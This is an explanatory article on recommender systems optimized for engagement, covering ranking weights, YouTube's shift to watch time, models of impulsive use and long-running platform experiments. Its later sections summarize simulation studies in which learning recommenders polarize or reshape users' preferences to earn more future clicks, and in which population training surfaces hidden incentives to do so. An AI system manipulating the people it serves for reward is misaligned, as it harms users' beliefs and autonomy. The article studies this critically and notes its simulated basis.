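# Recommender systems optimized for engagement: immediate feedback and delayed harms

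## How a feed learns from clicks and watch time

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a much larger pool. YouTube uses one to fill its homepage, and Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X use them to arrange their main feeds. The older alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Instagram and Twitter moved away from it in 2016. Most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Engagement here means any action a user takes on an item, including clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching.

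Clicks and watch time are recorded within seconds or minutes. If a feed worsens someone's sleep, mood, habits or political beliefs, the change will probably take weeks or years to show, and no button records it. Critics of engagement ranking worry that training a system on the fast responses will increase them at the expense of the slow outcomes. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what the software predicts, how the company uses those predictions to rank posts, and how long it waits before judging the result.

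### From a pool of items to a ranked feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, divides the work of building a feed into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then selects a manageable set of plausible items. The pool can contain billions of items, so this step has to use little computation. Ranking scores each candidate for a particular user, and re-ranking adjusts the order for other goals, such as avoiding five posts in a row on the same subject.

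X is the most detailed public example because it has published much of its code. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes how X builds a new "For You" feed at every request. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and two others search the rest of the network. The software removes duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old and posts the user has already seen. A model named Phoenix narrows millions of possible posts to a small selection. For each remaining post, it estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, look at it for a long time, mute the author or report it, among other actions. X then multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75 and lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

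Each time a feed displays an item, the platform logs who saw it, what that person had done before and what they did next. The model learns its probabilities from huge numbers of these records. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it assigns high probabilities to responses that occurred and low ones to responses that did not. Engineers used to choose by hand which facts about users and posts the model should consider. X announced in January 2026 that it had dropped all such hand-built features and now relied on a model that uses the user's engagement history. Cristos Goodrow, who has long led the development of YouTube's recommendation system, wrote on the YouTube blog in 2021 that the system learns every day from more than 80 billion signals.

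Each newly trained model chooses the next day's items, and people's responses to those items train the next version. Only displayed items draw responses, so the log holds no direct evidence of how a user would have responded to anything else. The pool of items also changes, because creators learn what ranks well and make more of it. The model can train only on responses that have already occurred and been recorded. The system logs a like immediately, but it has no way to record a low mood three months later that can't be tied to a particular post.

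### The value model

A dozen probabilities per post do not yet make an order. For that, platforms use a value model, the formula that combines predicted responses into one score. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = (weight on likes × probability of a like) + (weight on comments × probability of a comment) + …

Suppose a user's feed has two candidates, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocative post about a local election. The model predicts that the photo is more likely to get a like and the election post is more likely to get a comment. The weight on likes stays at 1.

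| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score, comment weight 2 | Score, comment weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Election post | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The photo ranks first when comments have a weight of 2, and the election post ranks first when they have a weight of 10. The order switches at a weight of 6. The company can therefore change the ranking by deciding that comments matter more, even if the posts and the user's tastes stay the same. Facebook made a similar decision in 2018, when it gave more weight to what it called "meaningful social interactions".

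Setting the weight for an action requires judging what the action means, which is often unclear. People comment on posts they enjoy and on posts that infuriate them. Moehring and colleagues therefore sort signals by how deliberate, effortful, explicit and unambiguous they are. Resharing a link without opening it is near the impulsive end, and filling out a survey is near the deliberate end. They also describe a newer design in which engineers assign values to past behaviors and train a neural network to produce the score directly, so the engineers' judgment enters through the training data instead of the formula.

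The weights X published on August 13, 2026 show how a company makes such choices. Antipov lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for a report. X multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of people who have taken it, and added a note to the code to explain this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would have almost no influence without a very large weight. Marketing advice, such as *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), quickly misread the weights as points for each action taken.

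With X's weights on likes and replies, the election post in the example scores 0.19 and the photo 0.15, before any adjustment for unfollowed accounts. If the model also predicts a 2-in-10,000 chance that the election post will be reported, its score falls by about 0.047, which puts it below the photo. A ranking formula built on immediate responses can therefore penalize displeasure, but only if the displeasure is also immediate. Nearly everything on X's list is something a viewer does when they encounter a post or its author, and none of it measures how the viewer feels a month later.

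When X released parts of its ranking code in January 2026, no other major social network had done so, but researchers consulted for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found the release of little use for understanding the service. The August version partly addressed this complaint by adding working weights and training code. These weights change quickly. By early December, the "not interested" weight had reached −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an outside reader of the code. The weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty for one predicted "not interested" fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79. In Twitter's 2023 formula, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply counted for 27 retweets and a like for half of one, which made a reply worth 54 likes.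 In the August 2026 version, a reply was worth 10 likes.

YouTube discloses the goals and inputs of its recommender system, but not the formula. A YouTube help page says the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which took effect for the largest platforms in 2023, requires some disclosure about recommender systems. Moehring and colleagues want companies to publish their weights, the metrics they use for long-term value, and the metrics by which they judge their product teams. X's release covers only the weights. The metrics matter at least as much, because companies also pursue goals at levels above the ranking formula.

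### Four things "maximize" can mean

"The algorithm maximizes engagement" is a common complaint, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could refer to four different things.

| Level | What people use it for | Typical measures | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Ordering items for one user | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | The response to one item, usually seconds or minutes |
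| Launch test | Deciding whether to ship a change | Change in clicks, views, quality | 1–2 weeks |
| Holdout objective | Judging a team's combined work | Change in views, daily users, quality | 6–12 months |
| Company goal | Steering a team or the whole firm | Daily users, revenue, rule-breaking content | Open-ended |

The launch test and the holdout objective both use randomized experiments. The platform randomly assigns users to two groups and changes the product for only one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, temperament, free time and every other trait, including those nobody has measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the product change caused the difference. A holdout group works the same way over a longer period, going without a new feature, or a batch of them, while everyone else gets it.

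Company goals cover the longest period but support the weakest inferences. A firm can track its daily users for ten years, but they have all lived through the same changes, so the firm has no comparison group to separate the feed's effect from that of a competitor or a pandemic. The goals still shape all the decisions made under them. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's corporate metrics guide both staff pay and the design of the recommender. According to Moehring and colleagues, product teams generally earn rewards by showing short-term gains in use, which leads them to focus on the two-week test.

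In principle, a company could choose the ranking weights that keep people returning for years. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want to do this but have no agreed method. Testing many combinations of weights would take many large, long experiments. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but biased, because people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that also affect whether they stay. Workshop participants did agree that actions that take time, effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, tend to matter more for retention, meaning whether and how often users return.

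Holdout experiments usually measure views, daily users and content quality. A company could run one for a year and still learn nothing about wellbeing because nobody asked the participants about it.

When researchers do ask people, they usually report the answers in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people normally differ. If people rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is a fifth of a point. On a bell-shaped distribution, it would move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile. The unit lets readers compare studies that use different questionnaires. For example, in a 2022 experiment cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed people tweets from their own timelines and asked whether they wanted more of that type. The answers were 0.18 SD lower for political tweets.

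Experiments need very large samples to detect small effects. By a standard approximation, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD). This is 1,600 people per group for an effect of 0.1 SD and 160,000 for 0.01 SD. Platforms log everyone's clicks at almost no cost, but to detect a 0.01 SD effect on wellbeing they would need 160,000 people in each group to answer a survey.

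### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's change of signal, the best-known example, shows both how much a better signal can improve a feed and the limits of that improvement. When Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team used machine learning to maximize clicks, and view counts rose sharply. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the engineers then noticed that someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a thumbnail of a spectacular punch and find a man in his living room talking about it. The viewer would back out and try another video, then another, and the system counted each click as a success.

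Some uploaders, such as the "Reply Girls", gamed the click-based system. In an interview about them, Goodrow told WNYC Studios that recommending videos by clicks was like a salesperson recommending the camera that most people buy. It would be better to know how much customers liked the camera after buying it, and watch time was meant to provide similar information about videos.

On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its suggestions, and it later began to adjust search the same way. The suggestions now favored videos that would add to the viewer's total time on the site, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter", as YouTube explained that year. Views fell by about 20% almost at once, and some creators phoned to say the site was broken. Goodrow told Business Insider that the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose significantly.

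Accounts differ on what happened to total viewing time. YouTube reported that it increased immediately and kept growing. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that it had fallen along with views, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That 17% rise would not quite offset a 20% fall in views. Perhaps views partly recovered, or the two accounts cover different weeks. For the later change to search, YouTube cited experimental results of "less clicking, more watching" but gave no numbers. The company reported higher retention in the longer run, and nobody seems to dispute that the large number of misleading thumbnails had been a problem.

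Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find two explanations in the literature for optimizing watch time. One is quality for viewers, and the other is revenue, since longer sessions leave room for more advertisements. The researchers regard the two as compatible, and YouTube's announcement mentioned both.

Watch time improves on clicks because it is measured later. People click on a video because of its title and thumbnail, and how long they keep watching helps show whether it delivered what those promised. When YouTube moved its measurement from the first second to the end of a session, it could detect disappointment that set in quickly, but not regret the next morning. Goodrow conceded on the YouTube blog in 2021 that "not all watchtime is equal", recalling late nights spent on random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then, YouTube had added surveys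 that ask viewers to rate what they watched. Gamba and colleagues consider it unresolved whether watch time tracks what people value in retrospect. X is now taking a similar approach. In October 2026, Elon Musk announced models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

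### How a harm can escape the signal

Delay is one of four reasons a harm might not appear in the data used to train a feed. For example, when someone is still watching at one in the morning, the log shows a long and apparently successful session, but the tiredness comes the next day. If the viewer eventually gets fed up and leaves, a year-long holdout experiment can detect this as lower retention. But if watching late becomes a habit, retention goes up, and the harm looks like a gain even in the year-long experiment.

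Other harms fall on people who never interacted with the item. A humiliating video, for example, generates watch time from the people who laugh at it but no data from the person it shows. Ordinary experiments are poorly suited to detecting such effects because they compare one set of viewers with another. If a new ranking formula leads creators to make angrier posts, both groups see more anger because they draw on the same pool of posts, and the comparison shows little difference. Cunningham and colleagues note this limitation in platforms' long experiments with chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on producers or peers.

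A harm can also be immediate but too small, item by item, for anyone to notice. The same workshop concluded that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction, wellbeing or polarization enough for a typical experiment to measure. But a platform makes many changes. If their effects added up, fifty changes that each lowered wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations would together lower it by half a standard deviation, even if no single test detected the decline. The effects may not add up or all go in the same direction, but a test too small to detect the effect of one change cannot show whether they do.

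Sometimes a company knows that users dislike what they click on but gives that information too little weight, or none. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted in Moehring et al.). Goodrow, writing for YouTube, reported no sign of this pattern there, so it may not hold everywhere. Facebook did not need a longer experiment to discover the dislike, because users had already reported it. The people who set the ranking weights decided how much those reports counted, and they could change the weights. In 2021, the company stopped boosting political posts for the comments and shares it expected them to attract.

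## Mathematical models of short-term signals and later harm

Which content performs better in a test can depend on how long the test runs. Suppose a platform can fill a user's daily session with one of two kinds of item. Item A holds the user for 10 minutes a session, and after each session the user has a 1% chance of quitting the platform for good. Item B holds the user for 8 minutes, with a 0.5% chance of quitting after each session.

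All users take part in the first session. With A, 99% of them return for the second and about 98% for the third. Adding up the minutes over n sessions gives an expected total per user:

A: 1,000 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

B: 1,600 × (1 − 0.995ⁿ)

| Sessions | Expected minutes with A | Expected minutes with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 14 | 131 | 108 |
| 103 | 644.8 | 645.2 |
| 365 | 974 | 1,343 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 1,600 |

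In a two-week launch test that counts minutes, A would win by 21%. B takes the lead at session 103, more than three months in, and ends up 60% ahead. The difference in quitting is already visible after two weeks, when about 13% of A's users have left and only 7% of B's. By the approximation in the previous section, a test with about 360 users per group would usually detect that gap. A company that counted how many users quit could therefore choose B without waiting three months, provided the quitting rates stayed constant.

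Suppose each session with B also takes half an hour from the user's sleep, and nobody quits because of it. B's totals are still 108 minutes after 14 sessions and 1,600 in the long run, and A's are also unchanged, so the harm doesn't appear in either column, however long the test runs. If the late sessions become a habit, like the late-night viewing described earlier, and the chance of quitting falls to 0.25%, B's long-run total doubles to 3,200 minutes.

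Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people value from what they choose, such as inferring that people who keep coming back to a feed must be getting something they value. Much of the theoretical work on feeds is about when this inference fails.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that the host would move it out of reach. The researchers deliberately leave profit out of their model. Their platform aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

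In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its values as what the user really wants. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- Value (v) is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
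- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- The outside option (W) is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

A session then has two phases. The reflective self gets what it came for over an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each worth v − W after subtracting the outside option. From then on it gains nothing, but the user stays for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive self. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs the user W. The totals are:

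Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user doesn't open the app. The table shows some cases with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | Span q | Moreishness p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer span | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
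| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Past the limit | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing either the span or the moreishness of the starting content can double the session from 5 items to 10. The longer span also doubles the user's net value, while the greater moreishness halves it. The platform therefore cannot tell from session length whether the change helped the user.

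The last row shows what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until the user abruptly stops coming. Sessions are longest just before the user quits, where the user's net value is zero, and in this example they last 15 items. If moreishness is all the platform can change, a platform that maximizes session length will always end up at this point. The result fits a familiar pattern in which some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

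Moreishness isn't always bad, since gripping content may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose the value of an item rises steadily from 3 to 3.8 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off at a moreishness of 0.5, with a net value of 11 instead of 10. Session length keeps growing until moreishness reaches 0.93, where the net value is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to net value only up to a moreishness of 0.5.

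According to the main theorem, if the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best content available, then it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A companion theorem shows that maximizing engagement is nearly harmless when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill. Junk food violates the conditions because people keep eating it after they have stopped wanting it. Most platforms offer both kinds, and a mixed feed has the average properties of its ingredients, so the harm from maximizing engagement depends on the blend.

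A platform would need other evidence to tell whether its content is moreish. It could ask users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction falls as sessions grow very long, the content is probably moreish. It could also track how many people visit, because longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are another sign of moreish content. If turning on autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

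The model assumes that the user's reflective self correctly predicts how long a visit will last and what it will be worth, so harmful content eventually drives users off the platform. In the case shown in the last row of the table, a user who underestimated the pull of the content would keep visiting. Each session would run to 16.5 items and leave that user 1.5 worse off than staying away, while the platform would record long sessions and perfect retention. The same underestimation would explain why nobody quits in the sleep example.

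The theorems also don't measure how moreish any real feed is, because Kleinberg and colleagues use no platform data. Field experiments, by contrast, have estimated how much social media use comes from self-control problems. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users don't change over time, although they cite evidence that habits may play a major part in overuse.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who choose by combining a habit system, which repeats previously rewarded choices, with a planning system that considers consequences. The researchers made most content addictive for some users and non-addictive for others. When the recommender optimized only for getting its suggestions accepted, most users in the first group settled into overuse, while those in the second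 gradually left for healthier activities. Adding a second module that earned rewards when users stayed away reduced overuse, but many users left entirely. Training both modules on every interaction produced a more stable balance. Because all the users were simulated, the study shows that the design can work under these assumptions but provides little evidence about its effect on people.

### Temptation and the alternatives to a feed

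Kleinberg and colleagues are concerned with how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at which item people pick, and at what they would do if they picked nothing. They give each item an enrichment, meaning its real worth to a particular user, and a temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. The user chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of the two:

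choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

A low λ represents a person who chooses impulsively. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one, because rating involves more reflection. Under this assumption, using ratings and clicks together can help separate the two qualities, even if neither measures enrichment directly.

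Take a user with λ = 0.25 who is deciding between a video platform and a gambling app.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Compilation of clips | 1 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Gambling app | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user gambles instead and gets an enrichment of 0. If it recommends the popular science show, the user gets 5. If it then adds the clips to the list, the user picks them and gets 1. In this model, an extra option does harm whenever it tempts the user away from something better, whereas in standard theory it can do no harm because the user can ignore it.

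Anwar and colleagues proved that the best strategy for a platform is to recommend the item that gives the user the most expected enrichment in the current round, taking into account the chance that the user chooses something else. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment. This strategy can favor dull recommendations. For a student who should be studying for an exam, they suggest recommending an informational video about language models, because the student would then probably go back to studying.

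In a test on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, the strategy beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation alone and enrichment alone. When the platform's content was more enriching than the alternatives, the click-based recommender also beat the one based on enrichment alone, because it kept people away from those alternatives. Whether an engagement signal helps or harms people in this model depends partly on what they would otherwise be doing.

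Anwar and colleagues also tested their strategy using MovieLens, a collection of 32 million real film ratings. MovieLens does not record which films people were recommended but passed over, so the researchers simulated those choices. They assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment, then estimated how tempting each film was. They tested the strategy in a simulation built from those estimates, so no one actually received the recommendations. They also say that the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it.

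### Breaks that raise long-run use

Most major platforms offer reminders to take a break. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2022) use ecologists' equations for predators and prey to explain why a company that wants engagement would interrupt it. In their model, use of the platform is the predator and the user's interest is the prey. Good recommendations increase use, heavy use depletes interest, and use then collapses until interest recovers.

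If b is the share of visits at which the system suggests a break, the equations are:

change in use = −α × use + β × interest × use × (1 − b)

change in interest = γ × interest × (1 − interest) − δ × interest × use × (1 − b)

Here α is the rate at which use fades on its own, and β is the pull of the recommendations. Interest recovers at a rate set by γ, and use depletes it at a rate set by δ. Use fluctuates at first, then settles at a steady level. This level is highest when the share of breaks is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that number is negative.

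When β is at most twice α, breaks only reduce use. When β is four times α, the system should suggest a break at half of all visits, which makes steady use a third higher than it would be without breaks. The system should therefore suggest breaks most often to the users who respond most strongly to recommendations.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method for suggesting breaks on simulated users based on about a million MovieLens ratings. It raised long-term engagement by about 6% over a system that never suggests breaks. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a threshold raised it by 5.7%, but only because the researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight. A slightly lower threshold reduced long-term engagement below the level with no breaks.

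Breaks have a different effect in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. A break is like an item with little moreishness, so it gives the reflective self a chance to leave. On a very moreish feed, this shortens sessions and makes users better off. A company that maximizes engagement would therefore have reason to reject these breaks, although it would adopt those of Saig and Rosenfeld. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement and wellbeing are tightly connected, so their equations include a harm only if it reduces use or interest. They leave out lost sleep that does neither, as the quitting example did.

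### When influencing users pays

These models assume that the user's underlying tastes stay fixed. In the quitting example, optimizing over a longer period led the platform to recommend the better item. Doing so becomes riskier if recommendations can change what users want, because the platform can then benefit from the change.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he wrote that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find what users like. He argued that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making users more extreme.

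Russell's argument depends on the system being rewarded for later clicks. A model trained only to predict the response to the next item gets no reward for changing the user, because the benefit arrives after its prediction has been scored, though it may still change people by accident. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system to choose actions that maximize its total reward over a sequence. If showing one post makes the next twenty more likely to get clicks, those clicks add to the reward for showing it. YouTube and Meta are among the companies that have worked on such recommenders, and some deployed systems now learn from return visits.

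*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a recommender as able to learn user tampering if its choices affect a user's opinions and that effect increases the recommender's expected reward. The recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its choices could not affect the user's preferences.

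To test whether a learner would do this, they simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. They added one rule, based loosely on field research, that seeing posts from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking posts from their own side, up to 75%.

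The system learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing and right-wing users. It first tested which side the user was on. It then showed mostly posts from the other side, which got few clicks but strengthened the user's existing views. In the second half of the session, it showed posts that the user now agreed with more strongly. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because no post it could show would change their views. It behaved the same way with types of user that were not in its training.

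Whether polarizing a user is worthwhile for the system depends on how much it values later clicks, which can be roughly calculated. Suppose that eight opposing posts raise the strong left user's chance of clicking left-wing posts from 40% to the maximum. The system loses 0.3 expected clicks on each of the eight, or 2.4 in total, and gains 0.35 on each of the next 15, or about 5.3. A system that maximizes only the next click would never show the opposing posts. Designers usually make a learner value later rewards less by multiplying them by a discount factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, the loss is worth 1.7 clicks and the gain 1.2, so polarizing the user lowers the discounted total. With a factor of 0.95, the loss is worth 2.0 and the gain 2.5, so polarizing the user raises it.

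Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned polarizing strategy with a harmless rule that recommends the first ten posts at random and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The rule earned similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing strategy.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the obvious precaution of keeping a system short-sighted can be harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself has caused. A news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions. It can also improve by changing its audience's interests or by driving away the people who are hard to predict.

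Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present when a behavior would improve performance, and hidden when the learner would not pick up the behavior even with unlimited training. Short-sightedness hides the incentive to change the audience but does not remove it, so a change elsewhere in the training process can reveal it.

In one experiment, researchers had an agent play a game against its own past. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate, and agents with ordinary training almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but many populations became cooperative because agents that had cooperated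 earlier now scored well and were copied. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same process could select recommenders that give up clicks today to change their users in ways that bring more clicks later.

In a toy model of a news service, showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Adding the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and within a few hundred steps the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The outer loop sped up these changes only once the recommenders were more than about 60% accurate. Below that level, recommenders with the outer loop caused less change than those without it.

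A platform runs a similar loop by hand when it repeatedly keeps whichever ranking model has done best over several months, although Krueger and colleagues tested only automated loops. They proposed rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from the changes it has made. This worked well in the game but failed in the news service.

### Measuring and penalizing the shift

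In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) accept that any recommender will influence its users, and propose that designers estimate the influence before launch. They train a model on past records of what people saw and chose. The model infers each user's changing preferences and simulates how those preferences would develop under a new recommender.

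To judge whether a change in a user's preferences is suspicious, Carroll and colleagues take the items the user ends up choosing and ask how much the user would have valued them under two other sets of preferences. One is the set the user started with, and the other is the set the user would have developed while receiving random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The following results come from the simulation with full knowledge of how users change.

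| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, largely by steering users toward preferences that made their choices easier to predict. Judged by users' original preferences, the content they ended up consuming had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. When Carroll and colleagues included the two comparisons in the training goal, engagement fell slightly below that of the short-sighted system, and the other two scores rose sharply.

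A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the exercise with preferences estimated from behavior. The systems kept the same ranking, and training with the penalty still worked. But the estimates overstated the unpenalized system's overall score, putting it at 8.9 when the true figure was 6.3. An audit using this method might therefore understate the problem it was meant to find.

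These findings about induced shifts come entirely from simulations, and in each one the programmers supplied the means of influence. Krueger and colleagues made interest grow with exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing posts polarize users, and Carroll and colleagues made some preferences more predictable than others so that a long-horizon system would exploit them. The experiments show that common training methods can find a means of influence when one exists, but not whether real feeds have one or how strong it would be among people who also have friends, jobs and other sources of news. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell's claim that click-maximizing systems already make people more extreme is a prediction about real users, which these simulations cannot confirm.

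The penalty also depends on a view about which changes in a person are legitimate. Someone who comes to love chamber music through a recommendation moves away from both comparison points, as does someone drawn into a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out a related problem with any system that relies on a fixed model of a user's tastes. If a person became interested in politics independently, the system would keep making recommendations based on their earlier tastes.

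## Platforms' long-running experiments

Platforms can test predictions like these on real people, but few of their experiments run long enough. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is based on a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users typically run at least 10,000 experiments a year. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

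Nearly all the published results from these longer tests are about how much people use the service, so the delayed harms they show are mainly harms to the platform.

### Early results that reversed

Facebook's ranking formula includes terms that lower the scores of low-quality posts, such as clickbait and links to pages full of advertisements. The company randomly chose a group of users and ranked their feeds with fewer of these terms. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items displayed), but after two years it was less active. Cunningham and colleagues took the one-month result from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They give no figure for the two-year difference.

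A manager who saw only the one-month result would have concluded that the quality filters reduced activity on Facebook. The two-year result suggests the opposite, much as in the quitting example, although it doesn't show whether people left or just visited less. Facebook probably also changed its filters and the rest of its feed during those two years, so the two results may be for slightly different treatments. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for long experiments in general.

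The delay was shorter at YouTube, which lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Goodrow gave these figures for a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr. A standard two-week launch test would probably have counted against the change.

Facebook also tried sending people only the notifications it judged relevant to them. They spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they were spending more time on it than the control group. Sigerson and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size. The early drop is unsurprising because a notification can bring someone back within minutes. The later rise would make sense if people who receive many useless notifications learn to ignore them or turn them off.

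Instagram has had similar success with sending fewer notifications. It used to choose them by how likely people were to click. Meta (2022) describes a replacement that sent notifications where they would most change what people did. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) describes a later system that penalizes repetitive notifications. It reduced the daily number and raised the share that people clicked. Both results suggest that many of the old notifications did little for Instagram, though neither is a reversal.

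Microsoft researchers deliberately gave some Bing users less relevant search results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches to finish the same task, so a simple count of searches would have shown higher engagement. They gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

### How common reversals are

Most of the specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought such reversals were rare, and overrepresented in publications because they make more interesting stories. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result had become significant in the opposite direction.

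These figures offer only limited reassurance about feeds. The specialists said that reversals were more common in content quality, pricing, and games that charge players so aggressively that they leave. A feed may sacrifice content quality for clicks. A comparison that stops at two months would miss any reversal that takes longer, as Facebook's may have. Companies also tend to stop ordinary tests with very large effects early and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes, so the available long experiments are not a representative sample.

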